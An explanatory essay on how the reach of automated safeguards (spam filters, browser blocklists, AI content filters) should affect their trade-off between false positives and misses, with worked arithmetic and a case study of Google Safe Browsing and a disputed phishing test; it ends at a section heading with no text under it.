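# How the Reach of an AI Safeguard Should Affect the Errors It Is Allowed to Make

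## What errors can a safeguard make, and what is its reach?

An automated safeguard is software that checks items passing through a system and stops or marks those that look harmful. Spam filters do this for email. Web browsers compare each address a person visits with a blocklist, a list of pages that steal passwords or spread malicious software. Social networks check posts and images. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, also use safeguards. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which one filter checks a user's request before it reaches the model and another checks the answer before it reaches the user.

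All of these safeguards stop some harmless things and let some harmful things through. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, so whoever runs a safeguard has to choose a balance. That choice is awkward even when the safeguard protects only the person who installed it, and more so when it covers millions of people who never asked for it. This is why a test of how much phishing (fake pages that trick people into giving up passwords) gets past browsers' built-in blocklists could set off a public argument.

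### Scores and thresholds

Most safeguards of this kind rest on a classifier, a program that scores each item for how likely it is to be harmful. Someone has to pick a threshold, and the safeguard then flags every item that scores above it. Google's machine learning lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a classifier that scores two emails 0.99 and 0.51 for spam. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, but with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. Google advises against using 0.5 when one kind of error is worse than the other or when harmful items are rare.

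A blocklist also has a threshold. An address is either on the list or not, but someone decided how much evidence it takes to put it there.

The score usually measures how likely harm is, not how bad it would be. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, warns about this difference with two example sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, even though many readers would find the second worse. Gemini's adjustable filters use only probability, while Microsoft lets customers of its Azure OpenAI service, which runs OpenAI's models, set thresholds by severity.

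### The four outcomes

Suppose a safeguard checks 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 harmless. The counts below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Each row shows the same classifier's results on these items at a different threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful and flagged (true positives) | Harmful but let through (false negatives) | Harmless but flagged (false positives) | Harmless and let through (true negatives) |
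|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 750 | 250 | 9 | 8,991 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 100 | 90 | 8,910 |
| 0.50 | 960 | 40 | 450 | 8,550 |

Four quantities follow from any row. At the threshold of 0.80 they are:

- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the safeguard flags: 90 out of 9,000, or 1%.
- The false-negative rate, the share of harmful items that it misses: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- The base rate, the share of all items that are in fact harmful: 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.
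- Precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 900 out of 990, or about 91%.

The developers of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, calculate both error rates this way. In the worked example in SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages*, the filter wrongly flags 2 of 1,500 legitimate messages, a false-positive rate of 0.13%, and misses 30 of 1,000 spam messages, a false-negative rate of 3%.

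People use "false-positive rate" in two ways. Some mean the share of legitimate mail that the filter flags, as above, while others mean the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision. *Spam and statistics* (Snyder, 2003) describes a comparison of anti-spam products in which the vendors had to keep their false-positive rate below 1%, and none of them asked what the term meant. For most of the products, the two figures were within a few percentage points of each other. For GFI MailEssentials, however, 56.3% of the flags were wrong, but the filter flagged only 10.4% of the legitimate mail. A reader who took a "false-positive rate" of 56% to mean that the filter flagged more than half of all legitimate mail would overestimate that share by a factor of about five.

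The gap can be much wider when harmful items are rare. If the invented classifier stays at 0.80 but only 10 of the 10,000 items are harmful, the safeguard still catches 90% of them, which is 9, and still flags 1% of the harmless items, which is now about 100. Precision drops from 91% to about 8%, so about eleven out of twelve flags are now mistakes, even though both error rates are unchanged. Precision depends on the traffic a classifier receives as well as on the classifier itself, so a precision figure from one setting is a poor guide to precision in another.

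### Why one error falls as the other rises

In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 makes the safeguard flag the 420 items that scored between those two numbers, 60 harmful and 360 harmless. It cannot flag only the harmful ones, because it relies on the score alone and the two groups' scores overlap. Misses fall from 100 to 40, and false positives rise from 90 to 450. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 instead removes 81 false positives but adds 150 misses.

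Real filters behave the same way. SpamAssassin adds up points for each message and by default flags anything that reaches 5.0. Justin Mason, one of its developers, published its error rates at several thresholds in *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (jmason.ie, 2008). At 5.0 the filter wrongly flagged 0.06% of legitimate mail and missed 1.49% of spam. At 4.0 the figures were 0.15% and 0.91%, and at 3.0 they were 0.43% and 0.26%. The developers deliberately set the default far from the point where the two rates meet because they thought losing a legitimate message was much more dangerous than letting a spam into the inbox.

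The counts behind those percentages also show that, as the threshold drops, the filter catches fewer additional spams for each additional legitimate message lost. Lowering it from 4.5 to 4.0 caught 261 more spams and lost 36 more legitimate messages, or about seven spams for each message lost. Lowering it from 4.0 to 3.0 caught another 771 spams and lost another 186 legitimate messages, or about four for each. This makes sense if the most obvious spam has the highest scores, because the spam caught at lower thresholds is then harder to tell apart from legitimate mail.

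A classifier that better separates harmful from harmless items can lower both error rates at once. If engineers retrained the invented classifier so that, at 0.80, it missed 50 harmful items and flagged 45 harmless ones, both error rates would halve. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan describe two separate ways to improve a diagnostic test. One is to raise its accuracy, as in this example. The other is to choose a useful balance between finding true cases and raising false alarms, so that the false alarms are not unreasonably many. Decision theory has a formula for that balance, which depends on how much harm each error does.

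Even when a safeguard becomes more accurate, someone has to choose how to balance false positives against misses. CREATE (2022), a report on security screening, points out that when an algorithm scores airline passengers for danger, the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is. Someone therefore has to set the threshold above which a passenger is flagged. A fall in false positives also means little unless the misses are reported too, since either a better classifier or a higher threshold would produce it.

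### What happens to a flagged item

So far, "flagged" has meant only that an item scored above the threshold. The action the safeguard then takes can matter as much as its error rate.

A hard block stops the item, and the person cannot override it. When one of Gemini's filters blocks a request, the developer's software gets an error code and Google does not return the blocked content. A dismissible warning is milder. Someone who knows that a flagged website is safe loses a few seconds and clicks through. A spam folder is milder still because the recipient can look for the message there, although a recipient who never looks has in effect lost it.

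Other soft actions are less familiar. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes detectors that a developer can set to "annotate only", so that they label content but leave it in place. François and colleagues give the example of Operator, a web-browsing agent OpenAI released in January 2025. It asked the user to confirm consequential steps, such as sending an email or making a payment. This interrupts the work, but a false positive adds only one confirmation.

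A soft action, such as a warning, makes false positives less harmful, but it also makes true positives less useful. A person can dismiss a warning about a page that really does steal passwords, and many people are most determined to click when the scam is convincing. Which of the two effects is larger will depend on the people and the harm.

A safeguard can also use more than one action. SpamAssassin's manual advises against automatically deleting flagged mail, because users will complain, and says that anyone who does it anyway should delete only messages with exceptionally high scores. Mason applied the same principle to his own mail, putting messages that scored from 5 to 9 points in one folder and those that scored 10 or more in another. In the tests on jmason.ie, 88% of spam scored over 10, and there were too few false positives above that score to measure. By using two thresholds with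 one classifier, he only needed to check the lower-scoring folder for legitimate messages.

### Five things that "reach" can mean

The SpamAssassin manual also describes the filter's default threshold of 5.0 as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user, and suggests that an internet provider set the same filter to something like 8.0 or 10.0. A provider handles more messages than a single user and serves more people, most of whom did not choose the filter. Any of these differences might justify the higher threshold, and they are worth considering separately because a safeguard can have wide reach in one sense and hardly any in another.

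A safeguard with a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags 90 items if it checks 9,000 harmless ones, and 90 million if it checks nine billion. But the number of harmful items it catches also grows as it checks more, so it isn't obvious that volume alone is a reason to prefer one kind of error over the other.

The number of people a safeguard covers is separate from the number of requests it handles, since one person running automated software can generate more requests than a small town. More people usually means more kinds of people, and an average error rate can hide large differences between them. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as safety filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It scored them out of 100 on their performance across all thresholds, so a badly placed threshold could not explain the results. On general prompts, the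 filters scored 5.7 points lower on average in the regional languages than in English, and they did worst in Tamil and Burmese. One small filter, LlamaGuard-3 1B, fell from 90.1 to 81.6. Some groups can also face more false positives. François and colleagues recount that early versions of Perspective API, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity, rated comments as more toxic when they contained words like "Muslim" or "gay". An operator with users everywhere therefore has much more to test than a specialist who picks a filter for one language and one purpose.

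Reach also depends on whether people chose the safeguard. A default safeguard applies to everyone unless they can turn it off and do so. An opt-in safeguard is one that a person or organisation chooses, or a different setting that they apply for. The person or organisation that opts in is often not the one affected. For example, Gemini's adjustable filters have been off by default since version 2.5, so a developer who wants them must switch them on. People who use the developer's app then get the filters without having chosen them.

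Choosing a safeguard is also different from being able to override or leave it. An employee may be stuck with a filter that the employer chose freely, while a browser user may be able to switch off a default in a few seconds. AI companies combine these arrangements in one product. All of Microsoft's customers can change the severity thresholds of its content filters, but they need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Google lets developers configure some filters, but according to its *Understand and configure safety settings*, they cannot disable the built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

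An error profile also has to include who is harmed by each error, along with the false-positive and false-negative rates at a given threshold. François and colleagues compare the question of who is harmed with road safety, where a standard may protect the driver alone or pedestrians too, and where a large vehicle that appeals to its buyer can put other road users at greater risk. They think that discussions of AI safety focus too much on a system's direct users. The two errors of one safeguard can also harm different people. When a spam filter misses a scam, the victim is normally the recipient, who could at least have picked another filter. When it buries a job application, the harm extends to the applicant, who had no say in which filter was used. With an AI model the pattern can reverse. Wrongly refusing a question about a virus harms the student who asked it, while wrongly answering one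 could in the worst case harm people who have never used the model. Letting someone switch a safeguard off is therefore much easier to defend when that person alone will bear the harm from what then gets through.

Should a safeguard that covers everyone by default balance false positives and false negatives differently from one that specialists choose for themselves? If so, why does wide reach seem to call for leniency in a web browser but strictness in an AI model that could help someone cause a catastrophe?

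## Does the number of people covered change the best balance of errors?

The number of people covered does not by itself change the best balance of errors. A threshold that minimizes the total harm from mistakes across ten thousand items also does so across ten billion, provided that the items are of the same kind and the harm from each mistake doesn't depend on how many others there are. Safeguards with wide reach often don't meet one of these conditions, and the best threshold can then be higher or lower.

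### When to flag one item

Suppose an item has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and that mistake has a cost, C_FP. Letting it through is a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice on average when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this inequality as their rule for flagging. Solving it for p gives a threshold:

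flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold drops to 0.1, and the safeguard should flag some items that are probably harmless.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, illustrates this with card payments. In the example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 23%, but a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%.

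The rule requires a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. In the invented table from the previous section, only 14% of the items that scored between 0.50 and 0.80 were harmful, compared with 65% of those that scored between 0.80 and 0.95. If both mistakes are equally bad, the filter should flag only the higher-scoring group, even though every item scored at least 0.5. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple and popular classifier, tends to rank items correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For such classifiers, Elkan recommends choosing the score threshold by testing different ones on data.

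### Choosing a threshold for the whole filter

Each threshold gives a filter one false-positive rate and one share of harmful items caught. Plotting the second against the first for every threshold produces the ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic), which shows all the error rates that the filter can achieve. The average cost per item at any point on the curve is

base rate × false-negative rate × C_FN + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × C_FP.

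Lowering the threshold moves the filter up and to the right along the curve, with more catches and more false positives. Provost and Fawcett show that the move pays for itself as long as the curve is steeper than

((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C_FP / C_FN).

The best threshold is the one where the curve flattens to that slope.

Lowering the invented filter's threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 raised the share of harmful items caught by 15 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 0.9 points, a slope of about 17. Lowering it again to 0.50 raised the two rates by another 6 and 4 points, a slope of 1.5. One item in ten was harmful, so if a miss and a false positive are equally bad, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only when the slope is above 9. Only the first step meets that requirement, so 0.80 is the best of the three thresholds. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, the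 required slope drops to 0.9, which makes 0.50 the best threshold. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, the required slope rises to 90 and the threshold should stay at 0.95.

### Why the number of decisions cancels out

The total cost of a filter's mistakes is the average cost per item multiplied by the number of items. The number of items scales both kinds of mistake equally, so it changes neither the threshold nor the slope. With equal costs, the invented filter makes 259 mistakes at 0.95, 190 at 0.80 and 490 at 0.50. With a hundred times the traffic, it makes 25,900, 19,000 and 49,000, and 0.80 is still the best choice. Elkan likewise notes that multiplying all the costs by the same positive number never changes which decision is best.

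More traffic increases both wrongful blocks and missed harmful requests, which people often overlook when they argue from large totals. If a default wrongly blocks half a million requests a day, that total alone doesn't justify loosening it, because the number of extra harmful requests that would get through has grown with the traffic too. The argument for tightening a default because even a tiny miss rate means thousands of misses fails for the same reason.

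Volume does affect how much a better classifier is worth. If engineers can cut both error rates by a tenth, the number of errors prevented is proportional to the traffic, so a company with a billion requests a day can justify far more work on accuracy than one with ten thousand.

### A default and a specialist tool

Compare two imaginary safeguards that each catch 95% of harmful items.

| | Default | Specialist tool |
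|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1 billion a day | 10,000 |
| Base rate | One in a million | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 5% |
| Harmful items caught | 950 | 95 |
| Harmless items flagged | About 500,000 | 495 |
| Precision | About 0.19% | About 16% |
| False flags per harmful item caught | About 526 | About 5 |

The default's false-positive rate is a hundred times lower than the specialist tool's, but its precision is also about 85 times lower. The difference in precision comes from the base rate, not the number of requests checked. If the default checked only 10,000 requests a day with the same mix, it would wrongly flag about five a day and catch a harmful one every three or four months, which is still about 526 false flags for each catch.

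The last row can also be used to test whether each filter is worth running. Compared with flagging nothing, the default saves money only if a miss costs more than 526 times as much as a false positive. If a false positive wastes half a minute of someone's time, a miss has to be as bad as losing more than four hours. For the specialist tool, three minutes is enough. The specialist tool's 5% false-positive rate would be far too high for the default, because it would produce 50 million false flags a day to catch the same 950 harmful requests.

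### Lower base rates

The base rate of harm is usually lower for a default safeguard than for a specialist tool, because the default checks everyone's ordinary activity, while specialists tend to use their tools on material that already looks suspicious. A lower base rate doesn't change the probability threshold, but it means the same evidence implies a lower probability of harm.

Elkan gives a formula for the correction, which holds if harmful and harmless items each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. Suppose engineers trained a classifier on a mix that was half harmful, and it gives an item a 0.9 probability of being harmful, or odds of nine to one. If only one item in a thousand is harmful where the filter will run, the odds become 9 to 999, and the probability of harm is about 0.9%. At one in a million, it is about nine in a million. Taken alone, a lower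 base rate therefore raises the score threshold, and a company that copied a specialist tool's threshold into a default would flag far too much.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), examined this problem in software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. A detector that catches every trace and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of the traces, precision is still 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even if it catches every trace. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a detector can be.

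That imaginary network had only a couple of dozen users. The base rate can be very low for a safeguard that covers few people, and high for a default if much of what it checks is harmful. An operator should measure the base rate instead of guessing it from the number of users.

A rarer harm may also be more severe. Moving from the specialist tool's traffic to the default's makes the required slope about 10,000 times steeper, but if a miss in the default's traffic also did about 10,000 times as much harm, the two changes would cancel out.

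### When the same person is blocked everywhere

Suppose two online services have the same million harmless users, and each wrongly blocks 1% of them, for a total of 20,000 wrong blocks. About 100 people lose access to both services if the filters err independently, but 10,000 do if both services use the same filter on the same information. The false-positive rate is 1% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many people lose access to both services.

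In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call it "systemic failure" when a person gets a bad outcome from every system they deal with. They measure it by dividing its observed rate by the rate that independent errors would produce. For the two services with a shared filter, this ratio is 100.

They also tested whether systems that share parts concentrate their errors on the same people. In one experiment, they trained separate models to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line and health insurance coverage for people in a US census survey. Across their datasets, models that shared training data generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, despite nearly identical error rates. Averages by racial group mostly hid the effect. Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent results. On photographs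 of celebrities, models built on a shared one concentrated their failures less than models trained from scratch. However, two services that run an identical filter on identical information will always make identical mistakes.

Switching to a service that uses a different company's filter may help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even across companies. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of them would have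 received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches for the job, so the 20% isn't a count of mistakes.

These experiments didn't involve safety filters. But Tasawong and colleagues measured the weakness in Southeast Asian languages as an average across many filters, so a Burmese speaker who switches to another filter could easily run into it again.

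Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give the best argument against worrying about shared algorithms. They point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If one firm turns down its second choice, the next firm can hire that person from the same ranking. They concede that this depends on the number of jobs being fixed. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, a candidate would have a better chance of being hired with many different algorithms than with one. A safety filter works like threshold hiring, so their argument does little to defend a shared filter. The filter has no quota of requests to approve, and rejecting one request doesn't free up a place for another.

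Sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns to hire one candidate each, using either their own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. Under fairly general conditions, there are cases where each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgement. When both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a ranking that may be wrong, whereas a separate ranking would have added new information. The result doesn't carry over directly to filters, because they don't compete for candidates, but people who use several services do lose a second opinion when all of them adopt the same filter.

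If losing access to both services is more than twice as bad as losing access to one, false positives do more harm on average when the services share a filter, so the threshold should be higher. Shared misses can favor a lower threshold, because a scam that gets past one service gets past both. In many cases a good appeals process would help more than changing the threshold, since raising it also lets more harmful items through for everyone.

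### Harm that grows faster than the number of errors

The cancellation also works only if harm grows in proportion to the number of errors, which is often false. A bank can repay a few customers whose passwords a filter failed to protect, but if thieves empty thousands of accounts in a day, other customers may rush to withdraw their money. False positives can compound too. People will probably forget one mistaken warning, but if they see one every day, they may stop reading warnings, including the correct ones.

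The table below uses the invented filter again, with a base rate of 10% throughout. In the "misses compound" columns, each false positive does 1 unit of harm, and the total harm from misses is the square of their number divided by 100, so 100 misses do 100 units of harm and 1,000 misses do 10,000. In the other two columns, each miss does 1 unit of harm and the squared formula applies to false positives.

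| Threshold | Misses compound, 10,000 items | Misses compound, 100,000 items | False positives compound, 10,000 items | False positives compound, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 634 | 62,590 | 251 | 2,581 |
| 0.80 | 190 | 10,900 | 181 | 9,100 |
| 0.50 | 466 | 6,100 | 2,065 | 202,900 |

With 10,000 items, a threshold of 0.80 does the least harm whether misses or false positives compound. With 100,000, the best threshold drops to 0.50 if misses compound and rises to 0.95 if false positives do. The number of decisions does matter here, but an operator needs to know which harm compounds to tell which way to move the threshold.

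If a single miss could cause a catastrophe, C_FN is very high even for a filter that handles few requests.

### Attackers who study the most used filter

Axelsson expected attackers to increasingly target intrusion detectors as more organisations installed them. Attackers gain the most from studying the most widely used filter, because a trick that defeats it works in many places.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss a similar worry about job applicants. If every firm uses the same algorithm, a trick that raises an applicant's score works at all of them. If firms use different algorithms, a trick that works on one may not work on the others, while a real improvement raises every score a little. But they also note that an applicant could pick one firm and learn to trick its algorithm. For attackers, this may be the more important point, because someone looking for a way to misuse an AI model or spread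 a scam can often choose the service with the weakest filter. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging the scores from many algorithms, so that a trick against one of them achieves less.

Whether attackers call for a stricter threshold depends on how well they can disguise their requests. The invented filter described earlier faced 1,000 harmful items, with both kinds of error counted as equally bad. At a threshold of 0.80, it caught 900 of the harmful items. Suppose half of those 900 attackers learn to lower their scores.

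If the attackers' requests now score between 0.50 and 0.80, that range contains 510 harmful items and 360 harmless ones. The best threshold is then 0.50, which produces 490 mistakes, compared with 640 at 0.80 and 634 at 0.95. But if the attackers get their scores below 0.50, a threshold of 0.50 catches none of their requests and still flags the extra harmless items. It then produces 940 mistakes, and 0.95 becomes the best threshold by a small margin.

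A stricter threshold therefore helps against attackers who can only partly disguise their requests. If attackers can disguise their requests almost completely, a stricter threshold mainly blocks other people, so the operator needs a better classifier or another kind of protection.

### Limited capacity for review and appeals

Volume also matters when people have to review what the filter flags. Provost and Fawcett consider a team that can handle only K cases, so the filter's true and false positives together cannot exceed K. They point out that changing the number of items can change which classifier is best, even if nothing else changes. The 2022 paper *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* goes further by taking such limits into account while training the classifier.

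Suppose the default's operator has enough staff to review 10,000 flags a day. The filter produces about 501,000, so the team can check 2% of them, and a random 2% would contain only about 19 of the 950 harmful requests. To review every flag, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the false-positive rate fell from about 0.05% to about 0.001%, and the filter would then miss more harmful requests.

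A filter that blocks requests automatically doesn't need people to check every flag, but it still needs them to handle appeals. If 2% of those wrongly blocked appeal, the default generates 10,000 appeals a day.

With fixed review capacity, the best threshold therefore rises as traffic grows. If the operator can hire reviewers in proportion to traffic, the best threshold again does not depend on the number of decisions.

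Reviewers also have limited patience. Axelsson found no experiments on how people respond to false intrusion alarms, but thought evidence from power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. They might then ignore alarms even if they had time to investigate them all. Axelsson also cites old burglars' advice to try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

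### Is a fixed cap on false positives arbitrary?

All of this assumes that the operator can put a cost on each mistake. Many can't, or can't get others to agree with their figures. With the Neyman-Pearson approach, the operator instead sets a limit on one error rate and makes the other as low as possible. On the ROC curve, this means drawing a vertical line at the highest acceptable false-positive rate and choosing the filter that catches the largest share of harmful items at that rate. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is much rarer than the other, contrasts this with the cost-based approach, which requires known costs.

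But someone has to choose the cap, and the usual round numbers look arbitrary. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the limit in statistical testing, usually 0.05, as a longstanding convention. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company's report on its own filter for attacks on language models, sets the cap at 1% and calls it "a deployment choice, not a theoretical constant".

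A cap doesn't remove the need to weigh misses against false positives either. With a 1% cap, the invented filter always uses the threshold of 0.80. At a base rate of 10%, that is the best of the three thresholds only if a miss is between about half and six times as bad as a false positive. At a base rate of 0.1%, it is the best only if a miss is between about 60 and 666 times as bad. An operator who applies the same cap to both kinds of traffic is making two very different judgements about how bad a miss is, probably without noticing.

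Goehausen and Sousa say they chose 1% because it is roughly the false-positive rate above which users report getting tired of alerts and start to ignore or bypass the filter. That is a sensible kind of reason, but how tired people get surely depends on how many alerts they see and how many of those are wrong, and a cap on the false-positive rate controls neither. About 73% of the samples in their tests were attacks, judging by a baseline score they report. With that mix, nearly every alert from a filter that meets the cap and catches most attacks will be correct. In the default's traffic, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would raise ten million false alerts a day, and fewer than one alert in 10,000 would be correct.

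Even so, a cap isn't always arbitrary, since an operator can derive one from the number of appeals staff can handle. The permitted rate should then fall as traffic grows. A cap is also arguably fairer. Under the cost-minimising rule, a rise in attacks lowers the best score threshold, so harmless people face more blocks because of what others have done. A cap limits that risk however many attackers there are. It also protects against bad estimates of the base rate, which are likely when harmful items are very rare.

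*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that a filter whose false-positive rate is just under the cap on test data is still likely to exceed the cap in use, perhaps by a lot. The paper offers a method for choosing a more cautious threshold that keeps the true rate under the cap with high probability.

The larger problem is that capping one error doesn't limit the other. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) capped one kind of error at 25% in predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and the other error rate was well above 25%. When the scores of the two groups overlap as much as they did there, it may be impossible to keep both error rates low without leaving some cases undecided.

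Their solution is to let the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided. It gives a definite answer only above a higher threshold or below a lower one, and passes everything in between to someone else. On the same data, this generally kept both error rates below 25% among the cases it decided. For a specialist who checks 10,000 items, a person can reasonably review a few hundred uncertain ones. If the default left one request in 10,000 undecided, its operator would have 100,000 more cases to review every day.

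## Why do browsers' default blocklists let so much phishing through?

Google Safe Browsing is about the closest real match for the imaginary default in the previous section. Chrome, Firefox and Safari all use its list of dangerous pages by default, and Google says it helps protect over five billion devices. According to Vumetric's *Google Chrome gets real-time phishing protection later this month* (2024), Google said that each day Safe Browsing checks more than ten billion addresses and files and shows more than three million warnings.

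Those two figures put a rough ceiling on the false-positive rate. Even if every warning were a mistake, Safe Browsing would wrongly flag only about 0.03% of what it checks.

Misses are much more common. The experiments suggest that most happen because Google has not found the page yet or because its software was shown a harmless version. People often attribute misses to the caution needed in a default used by billions, which is partly right.

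### How a page gets onto the list

Three Google engineers, Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif (2010), in *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*, described how the system worked in 2009. Google has changed it since, but their account includes error rates as well as the steps:

1. Google collected suspicious addresses. Users reported about a thousand a day, and Gmail's spam filters supplied about five million. For privacy, Google took an address from Gmail only if several people had received it.
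2. Software discarded invalid addresses and those of 2,778 well-known sites, such as citibank.com.
3. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, opened each remaining page and recorded its text, its links and where it was hosted. About 87% of phishing pages had a password field, compared with about 17% of the others.
4. A classifier estimated the probability that the page was phishing. If this was above 0.5, the page normally went straight onto the list. If the page was popular, a person checked it first.
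5. Software merged similar addresses into broader patterns, so that one entry could block a whole group of pages.

For years, browsers downloaded a fresh copy of the list every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) said that most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes, which means many appeared and disappeared between updates. Chrome now checks in real time by default. It turns the address into a short code, encrypts part of that code and sends it through a server run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's IP address. Google then compares the code with its current list without learning who sent it. If there is a match, Chrome shows a warning instead of the page.

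Chrome also has two small classifiers that run on the user's device, one for a page's content and one for its appearance. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) uses the browser's source code to explain how they work. If either score passes its threshold, Chrome warns the user and reports the page to Google, which can add it to the blocklist for everyone.

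The real-time check in the standard mode covers only pages Google has confirmed as dangerous. Users who switch on Enhanced Protection share more data with Google, which can then warn them about pages it has not yet confirmed. Microsoft Edge has its own default, Defender SmartScreen.

In 2009, Whittaker and colleagues at Google deliberately put precision ahead of catching every phishing page. Only about 1% of the pages they examined were phishing, so they needed a false-positive rate of about 0.1% just to make 90% of their flags correct. In a test that August, their classifier caught 92% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of the others. But they checked its results against Google's own blocklist, so a phishing page that Google had never recognised would have counted as harmless.

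### The Norn Labs test

In March 2026, *Google Safe Browsing missed 84% of confirmed phishing sites* (jdup7, 2026) started an argument on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The post linked to a test by Norn Labs, a small security company whose staff had manually checked 263 suspicious addresses and judged 254 to be phishing and 9 legitimate. When the company scanned the phishing sites, Safe Browsing had flagged only about 40 of them.

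Norn Labs makes a browser extension called *Muninn*, which checks pages against the company's own database and uses AI to look for new threats. Its automatic scan caught 238 of the 254 phishing sites but also flagged 6 of the 9 legitimate ones. A slower "deep scan", which the user has to request, caught all 254 phishing sites but also flagged all 9 legitimate ones. Several commenters pointed out that a program that called every page phishing would have got the same result as the deep scan.

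The company replied that it never meant the nine sites to represent normal browsing. People had submitted them as suspicious, so they were unusually hard to tell from phishing, and the company had left out many legitimate sites its tool had passed.

That is a fair defence, and a later study shows how much the choice of legitimate sites can affect the rate of false alarms. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that investigates possible scam sites. They tested it on 1,500 legitimate sites, such as shops and lenders, that offered the same kinds of things as the scams, and it wrongly flagged 47, or 3.1%. They then ran it on more than 550,000 newly active sites, and it wrongly flagged 12, or about 0.002%. The rate fell more than a thousandfold because most of the newly active sites looked nothing like scams.

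So the Norn Labs figures don't show that Muninn would block two-thirds of the ordinary web, but nine sites are too few to show that it would be usable as a default. A filter that wrongly flagged a quarter of all legitimate sites would still have about a 7.5% chance of flagging none of the nine. Without a false-positive rate, Muninn's 94% catch rate can't be fairly compared with Safe Browsing's 16%.

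To see why the missing number matters, suppose one page in 10,000 is phishing, and a tool catches 94% of phishing pages but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. In a million page visits, it would catch 94 of the 100 phishing pages and wrongly flag about 10,000 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of flagged pages that are phishing, would be about 0.9%. With the error rates from Google's 2009 test, the tool would catch 92 phishing pages and wrongly flag about 100 legitimate ones, for a precision of 48%.

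The first tool could still be very good for checking a link that someone already distrusts. If half of such links are phishing, about 99% of its flags would be correct. Norn Labs made roughly this argument for the deep scan, saying that extra false alarms are acceptable when a person is investigating a link. The argument works for a tool with a 1% false-positive rate, but not for a scan that flags every link, because its flags don't help the user distinguish phishing from safe links.

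Critics also objected that Norn Labs checked each site against Safe Browsing only once, so a site that Google flagged an hour later still counted as a miss. Norn Labs accepted this and said that Safe Browsing probably catches close to none of these sites when they launch and more as time passes. It added that most people have no protection beyond their browser and email provider, so a late warning matters whatever the engineering reasons for it.

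Others dismissed the test as marketing. Norn Labs answered that the extension was free and that the addresses came from public sources, though it wouldn't rule out selling something later. Because the company has a stake in the result, it is worth comparing with other measurements, which suggest that 84% is high for ordinary phishing but not absurd. Kaur and colleagues found that Safe Browsing initially missed about 56% of sites that tried to steal login details. In *PhishLang*, an earlier study described below, the figure was about 49%.

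### What a wrong listing does to a site owner

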